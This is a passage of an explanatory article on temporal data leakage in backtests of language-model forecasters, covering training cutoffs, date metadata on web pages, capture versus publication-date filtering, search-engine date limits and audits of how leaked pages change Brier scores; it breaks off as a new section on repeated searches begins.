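# Temporal data leakage when language models are tested on past events, and how chronological filtering limits it

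## What is temporal leakage, and why are language models tested on past events?

Temporal leakage occurs when a model that should be predicting from a given date has access to information from after that date. People who test trading strategies on old market data have long had to guard against it. It now also affects tests of language models, because researchers often measure how well these models forecast by asking them about events that have already happened. If a model gets the answer from a web page or from its training, the test no longer measures forecasting.

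A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it answers questions the same way. It stores what it learns in numerical parameters, which stop changing when training ends. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains nothing. For newer information, the model depends on retrieval, a search step that finds documents on the web or in a stored collection and adds their text to the question. Many recent forecasting tests use agents, in which the model chooses what to search for, reads the results, may search again, and then gives a probability.

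### Why researchers do not simply wait

The cleanest forecasting test uses questions that are still open. The model gives a probability, and researchers score it once the outcome is known. The outcome cannot leak because no record of it exists when the model answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this method, known as live evaluation, the gold standard. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) used it for a whole football tournament, collecting predictions before kickoff, but notes that almost all published forecasting tests of language models use past events.

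Researchers test language models on past events because waiting for future ones takes a long time. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, poses 500 questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that a new model still needs about 50 days of predictions before its score is reliable. GPT-5 entered the round of 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a live tournament between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported the outcome of its summer season on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

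New models come out too often for tests that take two months. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested ten models on FABench, which they introduced in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, and nine of the ten had been released between July and October 2026. A team that wants to know whether a new search tool improves its agent also cannot spend two months testing each variant.

Besides taking time, live tests are hard to compare. A test in March and another in September use different questions, and one set may be easier. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the ForecastBench questions that superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy) answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues therefore rank all forecasters by a score that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, and they acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters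 depends entirely on extrapolation through other models.

Researchers also cannot rerun a live test. Once a question's outcome is public, the question cannot be used in another live test, which Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, consider a waste of the work that went into writing it. Web pages and search results will also have changed by the time a second experiment starts. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, note that when each live system does its own searching, its score does not separate what it found from how well it reasoned.

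A backtest lets researchers test a model's forecasting without waiting for events to happen. They pick a past date, pose a question that was open then, allow the model only information that was public by that date, and score the answer. They can put the same question to any number of models, with or without search. Other papers call this procedure "retrospective forecasting", "pastcasting" or "retrodiction". According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), how closely backtest results match live performance remains unknown.

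Backtesting is common in quantitative finance, but FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains why it fits language models awkwardly. An analyst can test the rule that a company is a bargain if it costs less than ten times last year's earnings on old prices, because the rule contains no knowledge of what happened later. Nobody backtests a human investor this way, because no one can say what that investor would have done in 2016 without knowing about Brexit.

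A language model cannot forget on request, but its knowledge stops at its training cutoff. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff it puts at July 2025. Without web access, the model has no information about who won the New York mayoral election that November, so asking it to predict the winner is a fair test. With ordinary web access, the first article it opens about the leading candidate will reveal the result and invalidate the test.

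### Three dates on one timeline

Whether a backtest is fair depends first on the order of three dates. The forecast date is the past date from which the model must predict, and nothing published later may be used. The resolution date is the date on which the question's outcome becomes known. The training cutoff belongs to the model. Ma and colleagues put the requirement in one line:

training cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date

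For each model, chronological filtering removes every question whose forecast date falls before the end of the model's training data. Questions that fairly test a model from 2025 may therefore be useless for its successor, whose training data runs past their forecast dates.

FABench supplies a good worked example. All 287 of its questions have the forecast date 1 July 2026. One asks whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for April to June would exceed the 0.6% first published for January to March. The answer came on 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put growth at 0.4% in its *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), so the question resolved "no". The office also issues monthly figures. Its June bulletin (ONS, 2026) covered April and gave 16 July as the date of the next one. For GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, the dates fall like this:

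| Date in 2026 | Event | Could a forecaster on 1 July use it? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Training cutoff of GPT-6 Astra | Yes, everything in the training data |
| 12 June | ONS publishes GDP for April | Yes |
| 30 June | The quarter ends | No figure for the quarter exists yet |
| 1 July | Forecast date | |
| 16 July | ONS publishes GDP for May | No |
| 13 August | Resolution date: ONS publishes GDP for the quarter | No |
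| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |

In the last row, the model was released after the question had resolved, but the backtest is still possible because the model's training data stops before the forecast date.

If the training data had run to the end of August, it could have included the 0.4% figure. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls a question "leakage-eligible" if it resolves after the forecast date but before the training cutoff, because the model may just recall the reported outcome.

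A training cutoff at the end of July is a harder case. The quarterly figure had not been published by then, so the question is free of leakage under Zhang and Stadie's definition. But the training data could include the July bulletin, which put growth in May, one of the quarter's three months, at 0.1%. Nobody had that number on 1 July. The inequality of Ma and colleagues excludes this case. Zhang and Stadie are concerned with memorised outcomes, so their looser criterion is enough for their purpose, but a test meant to measure prediction from 1 July needs the stricter one.

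### Publication date, not event date

Wang and colleagues write, "What counts is when information is published, not when events occur". In the GDP question, the quarter had ended by the forecast date, so all the economic activity that would enter the estimate had already taken place. Predicting the figure was still a forecast because no one could look it up yet.

A forecaster on 1 July could legitimately use the ONS bulletin of 12 June, which reported that GDP had fallen by 0.1% in April but grown by 0.7% over the three months to April. The test should measure how well the forecaster weighs the monthly fall against the three-month growth. The 0.4% figure covers some of the same weeks, but it was not available on 1 July.

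The rule also allows material about the future, such as a central bank's guidance, a film's opening date or an analyst's prediction, if it was public before the forecast date.

Sometimes the answer to a question is public long before the event. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that replays the news day by day from 24 December 2025. One candidate question asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles on 13 April 2026. The organisation had already named Mexico in a notice on 16 January. A model with web search judged that the answer could be inferred even earlier, on 11 November 2025, because Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only the United States and Mexico were nearing the same threshold of twelve months of local transmission.

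Goel and colleagues discarded the question. An agent could have answered "Mexico" without breaking any rule or seeing leaked later information, but it would not have been forecasting. The team now moves each resolution date back to the earliest day on which public evidence settles the answer.

### How later information gets in

The most obvious route is through retrieved documents. An agent that works on the GDP question in October can find the August bulletin, and news stories about it, with a single search. Restricting the search to pages dated before 1 July does not reliably prevent this. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches with date filters after the outcomes were known, the results nearly stated the answer for up to 92% of the questions.

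A question can reveal information about its outcome, even to a model with no search tool. Someone who writes a question after the event knows the outcome, which can influence what they ask. Wang and colleagues took the 0.6% threshold in the GDP question from the previous quarter's first estimate, using a fixed rule that ignores the outcome. If a writer had chosen the threshold to suit the 0.4% outcome, the question would have contained a hint. Paleka and colleagues point out that keeping only questions that have already resolved can also reveal how some of them resolved.

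Outcomes can also leak through the model's own training, even if the test question never appears in the training data. Zhang and Stadie trace this leak to ordinary text from between the forecast date and the training cutoff, such as news reports and commentary that reflect how events went. Filtering retrieved documents cannot stop it, because the information is already in the model's parameters. The usual defence is to choose questions from after the training cutoff, though Paleka and colleagues call stated cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

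### What a leak does to the score

Most of these tests use the Brier score. For each question it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score for a test is the average over its *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
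|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 without knowing anything, so 0.25 serves as the baseline. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect to score 0.24 by answering 0.6, but about 0.36 by answering 0.95. If the event happened and a leak exposed the model to that outcome, the model can answer 0.95 at almost no risk, which lowers its score on that question from 0.16 (for answering 0.6) to 0.0025.

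Leaked answers to a small share of questions can noticeably improve a forecaster's score. A forecaster with no leaked information who assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of a hundred events, sixty of which happen, gets a Brier score of 0.24. If the answers to twenty of these questions leak, in the same proportion of yes and no, and the forecaster assigns 0.95 to the correct answer on each, the score improves to about 0.19. By comparison, Bastani and colleagues report that the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, nearly two years apart, was 0.03 on ForecastBench. Their scores adjust for difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but a leak in one question out of five can clearly look like the improvement from one model generation to the next.

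Forecasters' scores are close enough that even a modest leak could decide which one appears to win a backtest. Tao and colleagues report that the opening market prices for the questions in *ForecastGym* score 0.215, not far below the baseline. The best agent in FABench, GPT-6 Astra with full search, scores about 0.173. Human experts and machines are now close too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In the Metaculus tournament, Wilson found the professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both of these comparisons between humans and machines were live, not backtests.

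When a backtest leaks, its score partly reflects how well a system looks up or remembers outcomes, so it can't be read as a measure of foresight alone. Anyone who relies on the score will use the system on questions whose answers are not yet online or in any training data, where neither ability helps in the same way. Leakage can also distort rankings. The agent that searches most thoroughly is likely to find the most pages that reveal the outcomes, and the model with the latest training cutoff has had the most chance to learn them, so the top system may rank first because of its access to answers rather than its judgement.

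## How does a chronological filter work?

A chronological filter is the standard defence against leaks through retrieved documents. It compares a timestamp on each document with the forecast date and drops the document if the timestamp is later. For searches that take place after the event, Tao and colleagues write the rule like this, with slightly simpler symbols here:

*E* = { *d* ∈ *S*(*Q*, *W*) : date(*d*) ≤ *t* }

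A search runs the queries *Q* on *W*, the web as it is on the day of the search, and returns the documents *S*(*Q*, *W*). The filter keeps each document *d* dated no later than the forecast date *t*, and the model reads only the remaining set, *E*. If a researcher tests the GDP question in October 2026, *t* is 1 July, but *W* is the web as of October.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a fixed collection of 18.8 million news articles. Its agents forecast each event on several successive dates. Articles they can read on one date remain available on later dates, so the readable part of the collection grows as the event approaches.

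The rule is easy to state and program, but choosing date(*d*) is difficult because a web page can have several dates and the formula works with any of them.

Researchers filtered by date before today's forecasting agents existed. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments with more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022. The researchers took the articles from the news archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that continuously copies public web pages, and sorted them by publication date so that a model forecasting on a given day could read only what had appeared by then.

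Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, searched two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, instead of a stored collection. They asked for articles from between a question's opening and a "retrieval date", their term for the forecast date. Each question had up to five of these, spaced more and more widely between its opening and its scheduled close. For the *k*th date, the number of days after the opening was:

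(close − opening − 1)^(*k*/5)

One question was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. It opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, so the formula gives forecast dates about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the opening. The question resolved "yes" on 20 April, so only the first two dates were usable.

Fitting all five forecast dates in before 20 April would have given every question the same number of forecasts, but it would also have leaked information. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline resolves early only if the event happens, so forecast dates calculated from the resolution date would be correlated with the answer. For any filter to work, researchers must first choose the forecast date without using the outcome.

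### The dates of a web page

A page about a football match can have at least five dates:

| Date | What it records | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When the match takes place | The text of the page |
| Publication date | When the page first appeared | The schema.org field `datePublished`, the line under the headline, sometimes the URL, or a search engine's listing |
| Last-modified date | When the site last changed the page | The schema.org field `dateModified` |
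| Capture date | When a crawler or archive stored this exact text | The crawler's own record; on Wikipedia, the revision history gives a time for every version |
| Retrieval date | When a search returned the page | The researcher's search log |

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary of labels that websites put in their code for other software to read. It defines the *datePublished* field as the "date of first publication or broadcast", as reproduced in *datePublished constant*, a pub.dev reference page for programmers. The *dateModified* field gives the date of the most recent modification, and more than 10 million domains use it, according to Schema.org's page on the field.

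Each site fills in these fields itself. Frontend Checklist, a guide for web developers, tells them to confirm that `dateModified` changes when the content changes, "not just on every deploy" (each time they put a new version of the site online). If the date changes on every deploy, old articles look new. It is worse for a backtest if the date never changes, because rewritten articles then look old and the filter admits them.

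Some publication dates are impossible. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, collected 17.4 million articles that Common Crawl captured between June 2024 and September 2025, and found publication dates from 1995 to 2029. Search engines also misdate pages. Paleka and colleagues show a search result dated January 2024 that contains the October 2024 announcement of the Nobel Peace Prize.

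Even an accurate date may not describe the whole page. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for Apple shares. The page's address and its date in the search index stay the same while the table of prices keeps growing, so a date filter lets the page through and the model can read the price it is supposed to predict. The project's filter therefore treats publication, last update and events mentioned in the text as separate signals.

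The event date does not determine what a forecaster could have read, but software may mistake it for the publication date when a site puts the match date on its preview.

If researchers search while a question is still open and save the results, the retrieval date is also a capture date, which shows that the text was public by then. If they search after the outcome is known, the retrieval date doesn't show what was available earlier.

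### Five documents, two rules

Suppose a model must predict the result of a match on 20 March using only what was public on 10 March, the forecast date. In April, a researcher has five documents to filter. The publication rule compares the forecast date with the publication date in each document's metadata, and the capture rule compares the forecast date with the date a crawler stored the text.

| Document | Publication date | Capture date | Publication rule | Capture rule |
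|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: preview | 8 March | 9 March | Admits | Admits |
| B: preview that the site later overwrote with the result | 8 March | 22 March | Admits; **leaks the result** | Rejects |
| C: undated page | None | 5 March | Rejects | Admits |
| D: article | 9 March | 12 March | Admits | Rejects |
| E: preview stamped with the date of the match | 20 March | 6 March | Rejects | Admits |

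The publication rule admits A, B and D. The stored text of B contains the score, so the model can read the result instead of predicting it. The rule also rejects the undated page and the misdated preview, although both were publicly available days before the forecast date.

The capture rule admits A, C and E, and none of them leaks. If a crawler stored a text on 9 March, the text was on the web by then, whatever dates appear in it. But a crawler may reach a page several days after publication. The rule excludes D for this reason, although a forecaster could have read D on 9 March.

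A text became public no later than its capture date. If the crawler's clock is right and the model reads the stored copy, not the live page, filtering by capture date cannot admit a text from after the forecast date. It can, however, exclude texts that were published before the forecast date but captured after it. These are mostly articles from the last few days before the forecast date, which may be the most useful ones. The longer the crawler takes to find new pages, the more of these articles the test loses.

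The capture date also applies to a particular text, not to its URL. If the crawler had visited B on 9 March as well, the archive would hold two texts under the same URL, and the capture rule would admit the original preview and reject the version with the score.

A common compromise is to use the publication date when there is one and the capture date otherwise. In this example, it would admit A, B, C and D, which recovers the undated page but still allows the leak from B.

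Tao and colleagues point out that a filter based on publication dates "errs in both directions", and counted how often dates were missing or wrong. For two weeks from 14 September 2026, they queried four commercial search services every two days about 150 open questions and saved 102,419 distinct documents. Only 36.8% of the documents came with a publication date, so a filter that requires one would drop nearly two thirds of them, even though all were public when they were collected.

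About 2,500 documents, or 6.7% of those with a date, were dated later than the day the search returned them. Like E, these were typically previews and score pages that carried the date of the upcoming event.

The true share of wrong dates must be higher, because this check catches only dates that were still in the future. Those errors would only make a filter reject pages it should accept. A site may later overwrite a preview with results, but the preview's date is correct until then, so evidence of leaks has to come from searches made after the event. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that for 71% of questions, Google's date limit let through at least one page with major information from after the limit.

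In their own tests, Tao and colleagues rely on the retrieval date because they searched while the questions were open. When they later show the saved documents to a model, they also hide any with a publication date after the forecast date. Of the five documents, only A and C would pass both checks. Using both checks excludes some valid evidence to keep a model from exploiting documents that appear to come from the future.

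### Assigning a date to every document

Common Crawl records a capture date for every article in its news archive, but not every forecasting test built on the archive uses it. Zou and colleagues sorted the articles by publication date. Lu and Zhang filter by capture date because the publication dates were very unreliable. They also limit each search to articles captured in the 60 days before the forecast date, and all 10,000 retrieved articles they checked met this limit.

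Ye and colleagues combine several kinds of date in Forecast-Dojo. For the publication date, their software checks five places on each page and takes the first usable entry:

1. `datePublished` or `dateCreated` in a block of schema.org data that describes the page as an article
2. the corresponding fields in a more general block of schema.org data
3. the `article:published_time` tag of OpenGraph, a set of labels that social networks use to display links
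4. `datePublished` written directly into the page's HTML, a format called microdata
5. an HTML `time` element, which can mark any date on the page and so comes last

The software looks for a modification date in a similar list of four places. It discards timestamps with a year before 2010 or after 2030, and uses the capture date as the fallback. In the finished collection, the timestamp is a publication date for 58.6% of articles, a modification date for 28.3% and a capture date for 13.1%.

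So about 87% of the articles have a publisher's date, even though all of them have a capture date. Using publisher dates lets the collection keep articles like D, which the crawler reached a few days late, but it can also admit pages like B. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a site may update a page without changing its metadata, and they run a separate check for leaks in the text when they select their questions.

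The limits of 2010 and 2030 exclude only absurd dates. A later step removed another 823,254 articles by keeping only those dated between March 2025 and May 2026, the period the collection covers. An article with a wrong date inside that period still passes both steps.

### Undated pages

Ye and colleagues found a usable date in the metadata of most news articles, while Tao and colleagues had one for 36.8% of their documents. Part of the difference comes from the search services. Among results from the last collection before each event, Parallel supplied dates for 56%, Serper for 55%, Exa for 39% and Tavily for none. The 36.8% figure therefore understates how many of the underlying pages have a date in their code.

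A filter needs an explicit rule for pages without a date. It can reject them, admit them or use a capture date if one exists. Researchers who rely on a search service may not get to choose the rule. When Tao and colleagues used Exa's date filter after the questions had resolved, it removed every result that Exa dated after the forecast date but passed all the undated ones, which made up 61% of the results. Researchers cannot audit Tavily's filter, because the results have no dates to compare.

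In the part of FABench that searches the live web, Wang and colleagues withhold any page whose timing remains unclear after a review. They accept that this excludes some legitimate pages. This is the safer mistake in a forecasting test, since a missing page usually makes the task harder, while a leaked result can make the question worthless.

### Time zones and the forecast date itself

The filter also needs a unit of time. Forecast-Dojo converts every timestamp to UTC, the international reference time, and compares calendar days. A model forecasting on 10 March can read anything dated 10 March, including articles from that evening. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses Exa, whose date filter works by the day, and is stricter because it excludes headlines dated on the forecast date. FABench also excludes the forecast date, setting its cutoff at midnight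 UTC at the start of that day.

Time zones can change whether an article falls before or after the cutoff date. An article published in Los Angeles at 6 p.m. on 10 March is dated 11 March in UTC, and one published in Tokyo at 8 a.m. on 11 March is dated 10 March. If a page gives only a calendar date with no time zone, software cannot convert it to UTC.

A one-day error in a source's date hardly matters if the forecast date is ten days before a match, but it can reveal the result if the forecast date is the day before. Ye and colleagues keep every forecast date at least two days before the question's recorded close, because reports from the closing day may already contain the answer and time zone differences make it unclear where the previous day ends.

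### Filtering before ranking

A search tool should filter documents by date before ranking them by relevance. Suppose it instead picks the ten most relevant articles from the whole collection and then removes those published after the forecast date. If the query is about a famous match, reports of the result may fill all ten places. The filter then removes them all, and the agent gets an empty list even though the collection contains good previews of the match.

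Forecast-Dojo filters articles by date before ranking them. It keeps a separate index for each month and sorts each index by date, so the search can skip all articles from after the forecast date.

With some ranking methods, later documents can also affect the order of earlier ones. Forecast-Dojo turns the query and each article into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, so an article's score does not depend on which others are in the collection.

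FABench's stored archive uses BM25, a keyword search method that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. An obscure politician's name might appear in a handful of articles before July and in thousands after a scandal in August. If the word counts included August, the name would have less weight, and a search for articles from June could rank them differently. Wang and colleagues prevent this by computing all such statistics only from documents captured before the forecast date.

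### Applying the check to every tool

An agent usually searches with one tool, which returns titles and short excerpts, and then opens a page with another. If only the search tool filters by date, the agent can still enter the address of a page of match results and read the score. The reading tool in Forecast-Dojo therefore checks the date again before it returns an article.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting agent with Forecast-Dojo's questions and the same method of assigning dates. Its reading tool checks each article's date. It also accepts only the identifiers of articles that the search tool has already returned during the current forecast, so the agent cannot open an article by guessing its identifier. Both tools return stored copies, so changes to the live page do not affect what the agent reads.

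The agent can also write and run Python code for calculations. Code with an internet connection could download any page and bypass the filter, so Ye and colleagues run it in an isolated environment with no access to the network or local files.

Live web search needs further safeguards. Some of the agents in FABench run in Codex CLI and Claude Code, which have built-in search. Wang and colleagues disable this search and replace it with filtered tools. Even for pages that pass the filter, they withhold the search engine's titles, excerpts and dates, because these are generated at the time of the search and can reflect events later than the article. The agent instead sees a title and sentences taken from the checked page.

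An error message can leak information too. If the reading tool reported that it had blocked a page for containing later news, an agent could guess the URL of a resignation announcement, request it, and conclude from the refusal that the announcement existed. FABench returns the same message, "could not fetch this URL", whether a page is withheld, blocked or unavailable.

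## How does later information get past a search engine's date limit, and how much does it raise scores?

The easiest way to filter by date is to use a search engine's date limit. A researcher adds `before:2021-11-11` to a Google search, or sets a date range in DuckDuckGo, and the engine should leave out every page from after that day. But the engine applies the limit to the date in its index, while the model reads the current version of the page. If the page has changed since the indexed date, or that date was wrong, the model can read about events from long after the forecast date.

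The 71% figure for Google in the previous section comes from *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), in which El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how often later information gets past the date limit. They also opened individual pages to find out how it had got in.

### Leaks on the page itself

One test question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The forecast date was 11 November 2021, the day the question opened. A search limited to earlier pages returned a database of missile launches that went online in 2017. Its editors had kept it up to date through 2023, so a model could look up the answer. Regular updates make such a page useful to someone forecasting live, but they leak later information into a backtest.

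Pages that update themselves, like the Yahoo Finance price table in the previous section, leak in the same way.

For the missile question, the search also returned an article correctly dated 2016. Its main text contained nothing from after the forecast date, but a box of related articles beside it included a snippet about a launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues note that advertisements and reader comments can also leak later information. A tool that saves only the main text would have removed this leak, but not the one from the missile database, where the later information was in the main text.

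A page's own dates can also be wrong. Another question, from 18 November 2021, asked whether one more country would join NATO before 2024. One page in the results was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023 and included other facts from 2024. Some backtests run a second check after the search, in which software reads the dates in each page's code and drops pages that are too recent, but this page could pass that check too.

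Leaks are hardest to spot when the page never mentions the outcome. One question from October 2021 was whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which included no war. Because the timeline is so thorough, a model can reasonably conclude that the answer is no. A filter that looks for sentences about a war after 2021 would miss this leak because the page has no such sentences.

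The engine should have excluded this page anyway, because the "2025/06" in its address dates it years after the search's 2021 limit.

### When the ranking reflects later events

A search can leak later information through the order of its results, even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Google ranks the results of a search limited to 2022 with its current system, which reflects what has become important since then.

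In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that search rankings can leak an outcome even when every article predates it. Suppose a model is tested on whether Israel will attack Iran, and the attack did take place. Earlier articles that predicted or advocated an attack now rank higher because they turned out to be right, while articles that argued the opposite rank lower, and many disappear from the web. A model limited to articles from before the attack will still find mostly those that predicted it, and will give the attack a high probability. Each article is genuine, correctly dated and was available at the time, but a forecaster searching then would have seen a different selection. Branwen points out that using old copies of the pages does not solve this, because something still has to choose among the copies.

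Paleka and colleagues looked for signs that later events influence Google's date-limited results. They searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, a year before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The first result was an ordinary leak, a page with the wrong date. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with the date unless one knows what happened in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although Wuhan is a very large city and the institute became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

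Other searches gave similar results. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 now returns a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal among its top five results, although he was then 14 and few people outside a forum for Barcelona fans had heard of him. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 gave prominent places to articles about conflict in the Middle East. A comparison search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly neutral pages about the date and did not find the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that day in 1815.

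These examples suggest that search rankings can leak later information, but they do not show how often this happens. The researchers picked searches where they expected to find leakage, and a comparison with only one neutral date is weak evidence. Nobody can run the same search on Google as it was in 2018 to see what it would have returned. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and describe such cases as strong hypotheses, unlike pages that plainly contain later facts.

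Ranking leakage is also hard to remove, because a filter that checks each page separately won't detect it. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple keyword search, which has no knowledge of events, or a ranking model from before the forecast date. They expect either could return much worse evidence than a modern search engine.

### An audit of two search engines

Before 2026, the evidence against date limits consisted mostly of examples like these, which could be dismissed as rare. El Lahib and colleagues therefore ran a systematic audit using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, with outcomes between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 different pages per question. They collected 38,879 pages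 through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

They then had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rate each page on a scale from 0 to 4. The model received the question, its outcome, the forecast date and the page. Its instructions explained the scale with an invented question about whether countries X and Y would ratify a treaty by 2024, asked in January 2021:

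| Score | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or nothing relevant | A copyright notice for 2024 |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | In 2024, the treaty's secretariat renamed a working group |
| 2 | A weak hint | In 2023, X joined a related initiative |
| 3 | A strong hint, or the answer to part of the question | In 2023, X's parliament introduced a ratification bill |
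| 4 | The answer | The official registry lists X's ratification and states that Y is not eligible to ratify |

A telling absence, like the one in the CNN timeline, could score at most 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement.

The table below gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each score:

| Most serious leak found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
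| At least on the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leak (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On Google, 33.2% of pages contained information from after the forecast date, as did 34.5% on DuckDuckGo. This includes harmless details such as the copyright notice, so the scores matter more than these percentages. Still, a model that read all the results would have seen the answer to about two in five questions on Google and more than half on DuckDuckGo.

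The reliability of these figures depends on the model that rated the pages. To check the model, two people rated 134 pages on the same scale, reviewed each other's ratings and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model matched their agreed ratings on 76.1% of the pages when scores 0 and 1 were counted as the same, since neither helps a forecaster. Most mismatches were between neighbouring scores. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

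The 76% agreement seems modest, and false alarms matter because a single page out of about a hundred can put a question in the "major leak" row. The model gave a 3 to one of the 68 pages that the human raters had scored 0 or 1. That sample is far too small to establish a rate, but if the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, and these errors were spread evenly, about 63% of questions would have at least one false alarm among a hundred such pages. The 71% and 81% could therefore be somewhat too high.

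The figures for direct answers are more reliable. The model gave 23 pages in the sample a 4, the score for a direct answer. The human raters agreed on 18 of them and gave the other five a 3, so all 23 contained at least a major leak. The model missed three of the 21 pages that the human raters considered direct answers.

The audit may have undercounted leaks because the model received only excerpts from long pages. If a page was longer than 7,680 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), software selected up to 30 short passages for relevance and variety, and the model would have missed a leak anywhere else on the page.

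Leakage was less common for more recent forecast dates. On Google, 46% of the pages contained later information when the forecast date was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 27% for 2025. (No question in the set opened in 2024.) DuckDuckGo's figures were within about three percentage points of Google's in each year. The researchers attribute the decline to pages having had less time to change.

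### What the leaked pages did to the score

The audit also included a forecasting experiment. El Lahib and colleagues selected the 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. These questions opened after the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, which this time acted as the forecaster. The researchers varied which pages it could read:

| Pages given to the model | Pages per question | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
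|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints to direct answers (2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong hints and direct answers (3 and 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Direct answers only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, which is hardly better than answering 0.5 every time, and 0.108 with an average of just under five leaky pages.

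More than 70 leak-free pages per question improved the score by only 0.002 over no pages (first two rows of the table). The model apparently gained very little from legitimate evidence on these questions, so almost all of its advantage in the leaky conditions came from the leaks.

The same comparison offers rough evidence that ranking leakage, which the 0 to 4 scale cannot detect, did not help the model much. The leak-free pages came from a present-day search engine, so later events could have influenced which pages it returned. If this had helped much, the model should have scored clearly better with those pages than without them, but it did not. Ranking leakage may matter more when a model reads only the top few results instead of more than 70 pages.

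When the model had the answer in front of it, it scored close to perfect on most questions. A median of 0.014 means that for half of the questions, its probability was within about 0.12 of the outcome. The mean is higher, and so further from a perfect score, because the model made confident mistakes on other questions.

Several things could have caused these mistakes. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model, when given only direct answers, sometimes overreacted to one misleading or misread snippet, and that the additional pages with strong hints helped it interpret the evidence. Judging by the check against the human raters, some of the supposed direct answers were probably not quite direct. The prompt also included the statement that the conditions for resolving the question "have not yet been satisfied", which contradicted the leaked pages if the event had taken place.

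The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 shows how much a model can gain from leaks once it reads them, not how much leaks inflate the average score on a whole benchmark. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, while most questions in their Google audit had no such page. They also gave the model only the leaky pages. In an ordinary backtest, an agent would find these pages among dozens of others and might never open them.

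A second reservation is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the pages and made the forecasts. If it misreads a page and the mistake happens to point to the right answer, it may rate the page as a direct answer and then repeat the mistake in its forecast. The link between leaks and good scores would then look stronger than it is. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using different models for the two tasks in future audits.

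### Repeating searches after the outcome

Tao and colleagues ran an independent test for *ForecastGym* in 2026, with different questions, search services and models. They had saved search results while their questions were still open, so they could compare them with what the same searches returned after the events.

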